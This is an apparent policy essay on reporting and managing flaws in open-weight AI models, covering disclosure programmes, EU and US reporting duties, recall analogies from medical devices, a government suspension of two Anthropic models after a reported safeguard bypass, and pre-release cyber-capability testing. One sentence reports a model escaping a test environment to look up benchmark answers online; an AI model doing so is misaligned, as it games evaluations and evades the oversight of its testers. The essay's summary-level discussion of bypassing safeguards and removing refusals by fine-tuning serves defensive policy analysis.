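*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports with rules for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, and shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone affected. The programmes would include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith.

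CISA's guide offers sample wording in which the company promises to treat such research as authorised, and to say so if someone else sues the researcher. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found safe harbours in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. But a safe harbour may not protect someone who tests for bypasses if the policy excludes bypasses.

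A company's promise also can't change the criminal law, and reform is slow. American copyright law restricts breaking digital locks but has a temporary exemption for security research, which supporters petitioned to renew this August. In Britain, a proposed amendment would require the government to review whether researchers need a defence under the Computer Misuse Act, but wouldn't create one. German computer scientists have asked for changes to a law that criminalises supplying some of the tools they use.

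Open weights avoid much of this problem, because a researcher who tests a downloaded copy on their own computer isn't entering anyone else's system, and the developer can't close their account. The model's licence may still restrict what they do, and some evidence is illegal to possess. If an image model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves examples to prove it may be committing a crime.

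### One report, many recipients

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security coordinators and public databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used different categories of harm. Many AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know that coordinators such as CERT/CC existed.

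These counts make the situation for bypasses look better than it is. For example, Anthropic's general vulnerability form is among the nine with a route to publication, but its weapons bounty has much stricter terms.

FLARE-AI, the reporting form the team built, starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form stops the ordinary process and directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material. The other answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, though a reporter can fill in up to about 30.

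The form then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the affected model. These can include developers, coordinators, incident databases and sites that host models, such as Hugging Face. The reporter chooses who receives the report, or downloads it and sends it themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy, so attackers have less to steal, although each recipient still has a copy.

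CERT/CC is one of the recipients and takes reports through the old VINCE platform. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's specialists review each report and, if it merits action, look for the same weakness in other companies' products. They can then arrange disclosure, assign CVE identifiers and publish a notice. A form that only forwards emails could not find the other affected products, because the reporter may not know which ones to name.

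FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. When it launched in July, the demonstration version delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The developers had tried prototypes with security researchers but had not measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also left the handling of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work. This is a serious gap for open weights, because the people who made derived models may need the report as much as the original developer.

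### Who decides whether it is a flaw

Cattell and colleagues argue that a vendor should not have sole authority to reject a report, especially when only the vendor can check it. They propose a panel of independent adjudicators. A finder would submit sample inputs and outputs to the vendor, and could appeal to the panel if the vendor rejected the report. The vendor could show the panel data that it wanted to keep from the finder. If that data didn't refute the report, the panel would recognise the flaw.

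The panel would judge each report against the model card, a document in which the developer states the model's purpose and limits. This allows for differences between models. For example, a developer might release a basic model with no safeguards, intending others to add them, and it would be odd to call the missing safeguards a flaw.

But a developer could also avoid reports by promising almost nothing. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" rule, under which a use that becomes widespread would count even if the developer never listed it. Somebody would still have to measure how people use the model, which is difficult when most copies are private.

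Their panel would work better for open weights than for closed models in one respect, because the adjudicators could download the exact version and run the finder's test themselves, whether or not the developer cooperated. They could also repeat the test on later versions, as Cattell and colleagues recommend for fixes in general.

### If the developer cannot help

The developer of an open-weight model should usually still get a report, since it may be able to explain the flaw or avoid it in later models. But the developer can't reach most deployers, because people can download the model without identifying themselves. Other organisations can do more to protect users, and they need different information.

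| Recipient | What it can do | What it needs before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Confirm the flaw, protect its own service, change the next version | The full report, in most cases |
| Download site | Label the file, contact people who uploaded derived models | The affected files and evidence of the effect |
| Company that runs the model for customers | Filter requests, restrict tools, warn customers | Enough detail to build and test a protection |
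| Maker of a derived model | Test its version and replace it | Usually nothing, unless many people depend on it |
| Government coordinator | Find other affected makers, warn operators of infrastructure | The method, if it has to verify the flaw |
| Deployer | Restrict or replace the model | The public advisory |

Hugging Face is a promising place to start, because its disclosure policy invites reports about AI and it contributed to FLARE-AI. When the advisory comes out, Hugging Face can use its lineage records to message the people who uploaded derived models. Messaging them earlier would be risky, since an uploader may be anonymous and could be the person who removed the safeguards.

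A cloud provider knows whom to warn when customers pick the model from its catalogue, and it may be able to filter their requests. If customers rent bare computers and load the weights themselves, the provider may not know which model is running. It could still send a general notice to everyone who rents the kind of machine that large models need, though the notice would be irrelevant to most of them.

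Many of the most capable open-weight models come from China, where reporting to the developer may also mean reporting to the government. Rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud that December, after the company told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell without promptly telling the ministry. It is unclear whether the rules cover a bypass in model weights, but a finder who sends a Chinese developer the full method should assume officials might see it. The finder could describe only the effect at first, and warn hosts outside China at the same time.

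People have had similar worries about American agencies, which sometimes keep flaws secret to use them. The US government has an internal process for deciding when to do this. CISA says that it takes part in that process, but that reports it receives for coordination are exempt. That should reassure finders who want a coordinator's help, though the exemption doesn't cover reports they send to other agencies.

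The US government also plans an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the programme could help organisations decide what to patch or mitigate first. For flaws in weights, its usefulness will depend mostly on how well it helps them prioritise mitigations.

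Not all of these recipients need the method. In the earlier example, where each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking, telling 28 of them gave a 43% chance of a leak. If only three of the 28 receive the method and the others learn only its effect, the chance that the method leaks falls to about 6%.

Security teams often mark a document with a Traffic Light Protocol label to show how widely recipients may share it. The label helps recipients avoid sharing the document too widely by mistake, but it won't stop someone from leaking it deliberately.

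### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available.

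The manufacturer files once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer's national response team then passes the information to the teams in other EU countries where the product is available. It can delay this in exceptional circumstances, which might be wise for a flaw with no fix.

These rules fit flaws in weights badly. If no corrective measure ever becomes available, the deadline for the final report never arrives. The Act also counts a flaw as actively exploited only if an attacker has used it in a system without the owner's permission, so bypassing a model's safeguards on your own computer doesn't count. It also isn't clear that weights are software under the Act, which defines software as computer code.

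A company that sells a product containing an open-weight model is more clearly covered. If attackers use prompt injection to steal its customers' email, the company probably has to report within 24 hours, even though someone else trained the model. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to report flaws in a component to whoever makes or maintains it.

The Act exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and hosting files on an open repository doesn't by itself make a site responsible for them. Organisations that support open-source projects ("stewards" in the Act) have lighter duties, but must report to the extent that they take part in development. A developer that gives away its weights to attract customers to a paid service might have trouble claiming the exemption.

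The EU AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules, but not if they pose systemic risk, so publishing the weights of a very large model doesn't remove the reporting duty. Developers of smaller models don't have this duty, whether their models are open or closed.

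Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The code sets a deadline for first reporting each type of incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as injury. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to its models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes used more than a third of the original training computation, and few fine-tuned models come close to that.

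Article 73 of the AI Act creates a similar reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has moved to postpone the main rules for those systems.

In the United States, the clearest duties come from state law. Since January 2026, California has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

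Federal law appears to impose no general duty to report flaws in AI models, although a manufacturer that builds a model into a medical device must still follow the FDA's rules.

The European and Californian duties mostly begin after something has gone wrong. A working bypass with no known victim is not a serious incident under the AI Act, and generally isn't a critical safety incident in California. A developer that learns of such a bypass in its released weights may have to consider it in its own risk assessments, but has no clear legal duty to tell the people who run the model.

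## Testing before release and withdrawal afterwards

A manufacturer that can't fix a dangerous product can usually offer to take it back. Nobody can take back model weights that people have downloaded, but developers, hosting sites and governments can each do part of what a recall does. A developer can also test the model before publishing the weights, while it can still change them.

### A recall of insulin pumps

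In June 2019 the FDA warned that a stranger nearby could connect by radio to some older Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps and change how much insulin they delivered. Too much or too little insulin can put a patient in hospital. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) explains that Medtronic could not update the pumps. The agency therefore advised patients to switch to newer models, and Medtronic offered replacements. In the meantime, the FDA told patients to keep their pump's serial number private, watch their blood sugar closely and cancel any dose they had not started.

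Patients wear these pumps outside the body, so they could switch to a new one without surgery, but Medtronic still had to find the patients. The FDA said the company had identified 4,000 of them and was working with distributors to find more, according to Harris in *FDA issues new alert on Medtronic insulin pump security*. The list of affected pumps was also uncertain at first. The Canadian warning initially covered pumps distributed between 2010 and 2015, but ten days later it covered all those distributed before 2015, according to Health Canada's *Certain older Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps may be vulnerable to cybersecurity risks* (2019).

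Medtronic wrote to its customers again in January 2023. Medtronic's *Urgent* (2023) asked everyone to return a signed form, even those who had replied in 2019, because the company wanted all remaining users to know about the risk. Medtronic had no confirmed reports of anyone tampering with a pump. It told patients they did not have to replace their pumps because of the flaw, which was milder advice than the FDA had originally given. It also said it would discontinue the pumps that April.

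Some patients were still wearing recalled pumps three and a half years later, and a few had probably chosen them because of the flaw. Fierce Biotech's *Medtronic recalls DIY-favored insulin pumps, citing cybersecurity risks* describes an "underground" market among people who used the insecure radio link to build their own artificial pancreas, which adjusts insulin automatically. They had a sensible reason to ignore the recall, and they were mainly risking their own health. Some people will keep a recalled AI model for similarly harmless reasons, such as a product that depends on it, but others will keep it because its safeguards are weak, which puts other people at risk.

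### Equipment that is safer left in place

Replacing an implant can do more harm than the flaw. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* reviews what happened when doctors replaced defibrillators that were under a safety notice. In a Canadian study of 533 such patients, the replacements caused more complications than the faulty devices did. Major complications occurred in 5.8% of patients, and two died after surgeons removed infected leads, the wires that connect the device to the heart.

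The same review cites a Danish registry of 8,380 routine pacemaker replacements, in which 2.9% of patients developed infections. At that rate, replacing all 465,000 Abbott pacemakers that had the security flaw would have caused about 13,500 infections. The firmware update might have disabled about 14 pacemakers.

Doctors are cautious about replacing even pacemakers that may stop working on their own. *Approach to patients with Assurity® and Endurity® pacemakers*, a set of recommendations from the German Cardiac Society, concerns a fault reported in 0.15% of devices. The society thinks the true figure is considerably higher, but it still does not generally recommend preventive replacement for patients who would not be in immediate danger if the device suddenly failed. The case for surgery is weaker still for a security flaw that nobody is known to have exploited.

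Factory owners also keep flawed equipment, mostly because replacing it is expensive. A new controller may need new wiring, rewritten programs and another safety assessment, so owners tend to wait for a planned shutdown and replace one production line at a time. Manufacturers plan for this slow replacement. Siemens, for example, began phasing out its S7-300 controllers in October 2023 but intended to supply spare parts until 2033.

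Developers of open-weight models could copy part of this practice by announcing, well in advance, when they will stop testing an old version and stop issuing advisories about it. Deployers would then know when to move to a newer one, though the date would make no difference to an attacker.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A government can withdraw a closed model almost completely, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm that Friday. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, and the company cut off all users to comply.

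The order was legally a licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. A second letter on 26 June let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days.

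The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code. If Anthropic's tests are right, the capability the government had withdrawn was still available in a model that anyone could download.

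Anthropic had an interest in that result, but four members of Congress from both parties also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. An official later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

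This disclosure went badly. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details and that the government had described the bypass only verbally. Working from the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Under an ordinary embargo, Anthropic might well have built the same filter without a shutdown. Even if the government could not have known in advance how serious the bypass was, it would have learned a good deal from a few days of joint testing.

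Anthropic also argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people use, since every company's models can be bypassed in some way. This is a strong argument against withdrawing a model whenever someone finds a bypass, but it doesn't establish how severe a bypass must be to justify withdrawal.

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the order would not have affected downloaded copies. US export rules also generally exempt software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, so the order might have had no legal force over the published weights.

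Axios reports that the withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of allies who had been using the models. A hospital or power company running an open-weight model on its own machines does not have to worry about suddenly losing access to it, because the model cannot be recalled. Open weights therefore prevent justified recalls as well as mistaken ones.

### Taking down a download

The company Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, in 2022 and later tried to withdraw them. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the public list of billions of web images from which the model's training data came, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The observatory recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that had no added safety measures.

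Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024, about eight months later, and gave no public explanation. Within days, someone uploaded a copy, labelled as a mirror of the original, to the same site under another account. People kept downloading it in large numbers.

The removal probably caused the most trouble for honest developers, whose programs stopped working because they fetched the model from the old address. They could fix this by changing one line of code to point to the mirror. Anyone making abusive images could also use the mirror, a private copy, or one of the many derived models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

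A newer version had not replaced the old one either. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering explicit images out of the training data. Many users disliked the results and stayed with 1.5, much as the patients had preferred the insecure pumps.

Licences did not help either. The licence for version 1.5 required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but nobody could check whether they did. Its copyright permission was also irrevocable, as is the one in the Apache licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-120b. A developer can put stricter terms on its next model, but people who already have the old one can generally keep using it under the old terms. Companies with legal departments may heed a warning in a new licence, but attackers will ignore it.

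Removal can still be worthwhile for very large models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits on a cheap memory stick, so anyone could keep or share a copy. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, and far fewer people can store or share a file that large. If the main hosting sites removed such a model within a day or two, many would-be users might never get a copy. After six months, there would be many more copies to find.

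Whoever removes a model should leave its page in place, with the advisory, the hashes of the affected files and a link to any replacement. When Runway removed its model, deployers could see that a file was missing but not why, so they had little reason to avoid the mirror.

### Four days before the weights

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American government AI institutes tested the model between those dates and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

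One test scored how far models got towards a working exploit for each of 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

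The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access, though the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

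One success in ten attempts is more worrying for open weights than for a hosted service, because someone with a private copy can keep trying. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. With only ten attempts tested, however, the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

The assessment helped defenders judge Kimi K3 before everyone could have it, but it came too late for Moonshot to repair the model. The safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting any of the attacks, and Moonshot could hardly have retrained a model of that size in four days. The hosting arrangements also limited which tests the institutes could run, and their published results do not cover a copy fine-tuned for hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports a further problem that emerged only in August,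 when the model escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Releasing a model in stages gives people more time to find such problems. The developer might first offer it as a hosted service, then give the weights to a few testers, and finally publish them. OpenAI staged its 2019 release of GPT-2 by size, publishing four versions of the model over nine months. Governments have also shown some interest in the early stages of release. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

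The best time to report a flaw is during the hosted stage, when the developer controls every copy and ordinary coordinated disclosure works. The planned publication date also gives both sides a deadline. Moonshot's hosted stages have lasted about 11 or 12 days, which may be enough to confirm a report, but Anthropic needed longer just to add a filter and restore its service. A stage of 45 days, the period after which CISA may publish if a maker doesn't respond, would be more useful. The developer would also have to say in advance which findings would make it postpone releasing the weights, since otherwise it will be under pressure to keep to the date.

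### What Moonshot left out

Moonshot took more precautions with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training text and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It kept general coding material. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

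To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts, testing both on finding and exploiting real software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

That reduction is real but small compared with the new model's gain over Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%. Without the cuts, the gain would have been about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of it. Much of a hacker's skill is ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

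The comparison with rival models is more favourable. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The released Kimi model did not beat that score, though the uncut version would have. Attackers who wanted the best open model for this kind of work therefore gained little from the release. But the comparison depends on what competitors have already published, so if every developer stays just below the strongest model available, one careless release raises the limit for all of them.

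Removing a skill is especially valuable if a model's safeguards fail, as this model's did when FAR.AI bypassed them. But Moonshot's scores are for the model as released, and somebody could try to restore the missing skill by training a copy on hacking material. The cost of that training would be worth measuring before the weights are released.

### Testing a model as an attacker would change it

Testers of a closed model can reasonably test it with its filters on, because users can't switch them off. If the weights are open, testers have to assume that a user will remove every safeguard outside the model, as Casper and colleagues point out. They also have to assume that somebody will train the model further, can give it tools such as web search, and can try as often as they like.

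OpenAI made assumptions like these before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models, says the company postponed the release for safety reasons. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as good as they could make them at biology and hacking, to estimate the worst an attacker might do. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish.

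This is a better test than counting refusals because it measures what the model can still do once its refusals are removed. Its result can go out of date, because better training methods and tools will appear after release and attackers can apply them to the old weights. Testers should therefore leave a margin below the level of risk they consider unacceptable, and repeat the tests after release so that an advisory can report any change.

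Pre-release tests should also cover changes made for harmless purposes, since even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. If tests show that training the model on customer-service transcripts, for example, has this effect, the developer can warn deployers on the day of release.

### Which safeguards survive

Cheap retraining can remove a model's refusals, so researchers have tried to make them more resistant. Qi and colleagues (2024) retested two published methods and found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples differently, could defeat them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make doing so expensive.

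The most durable protection so far comes from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons from the data for several models of about seven billion parameters. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about biological threats. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods, and the filtering did not harm their other abilities. It took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

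These models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. An attacker would first have to find that information, which is a real obstacle for a beginner but much less of one for a trained biologist.

Filtering also fails in some cases. Casper and colleagues cite Wallace's team, who found it ineffective for gpt-oss. From the available studies, Casper's team suggests that filtering works best for whole fields of science and engineering, and poorly for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. They consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. Moonshot's modest reduction is consistent with attack and defence being hard to separate.

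Refusals are still useful in open-weight models, since many people will use the model through a host or won't bother to alter it. But a developer should not rely on refusals to contain an ability that would be intolerable in an attacker's hands. If filtering can't remove the ability and further training can easily bring it out, the developer's remaining option is to keep the weights private.

### The rule for medical devices, and the price of waiting

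Since March 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to submit, before sale, a plan for handling vulnerabilities found afterwards, including coordinated disclosure, and to make updates available. The FDA's February guidance on these submissions, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), says reviewers will consider whether a device can receive secure and timely updates.

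An open-weight model would fail that test however safe it was, so applying the rule literally would amount to a ban. The guidance also says the amount of evidence should match the risk, which is easier to apply to AI models. In the FDA's example, a thermometer that connects to nothing needs little security documentation, but one that helps control a critical process needs much more. By the same logic, a developer that can't promise repairs should provide stronger evidence of safety before release, and more of it for a more capable model.

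Before publishing the weights, the developer could also prepare for disclosure by setting up an address for reports, publishing file hashes, arranging contacts at the main hosts and saying how long it will issue advisories. This takes little effort before release and is much harder to organise in the week after somebody reports a backdoor.

Testing delays a model's release, and the people waiting for it bear part of the burden, but a longer delay may still be justified for open weights. Suppose that a month of testing has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that the developer can fix, and that the flaw would otherwise cause one unit of harm in each of the 24 months that people use the model. If the model is closed and its developer would have found and fixed the flaw two months after release anyway, testing prevents an expected 0.2 units of harm (10% of two). If the flaw is a safeguard bypass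 in open weights that later fixes don't reach, testing prevents an expected 2.4 units (10% of 24).

The test is therefore worth twelve times as much for the open model. The difference is smaller for a flaw that harms deployers, because some of them would install a corrected version. If half of the harm stopped after two months, the test would prevent 1.3 units. Further months of testing would probably find less. Delaying release also achieves little if an equally capable open model is already available.

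Delaying the release of a model's weights limits what outside researchers can study in the meantime. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the best available, and do so more thoroughly than they could have through a hosted service. A developer can lend the weights to selected researchers first, but a single leak makes them public. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a link for anyone to download it. Letting researchers run and fine-tune the model on the developer's own machines is safer, but they lose some independence.

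Smaller developers have less money for testing and often can't use a hosted model, for instance because their customers' records must stay in the building. CFG notes that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. A release delay of a month or two would do most small developers fairly little harm, because they could keep using the previous open models. Requiring all of them to repeat a large laboratory's tests would be a far greater burden. Someone who adapts a published model to summarise dental records should be able to rely on the original developer's results for what the model can do, and test only what the adaptation might have changed.
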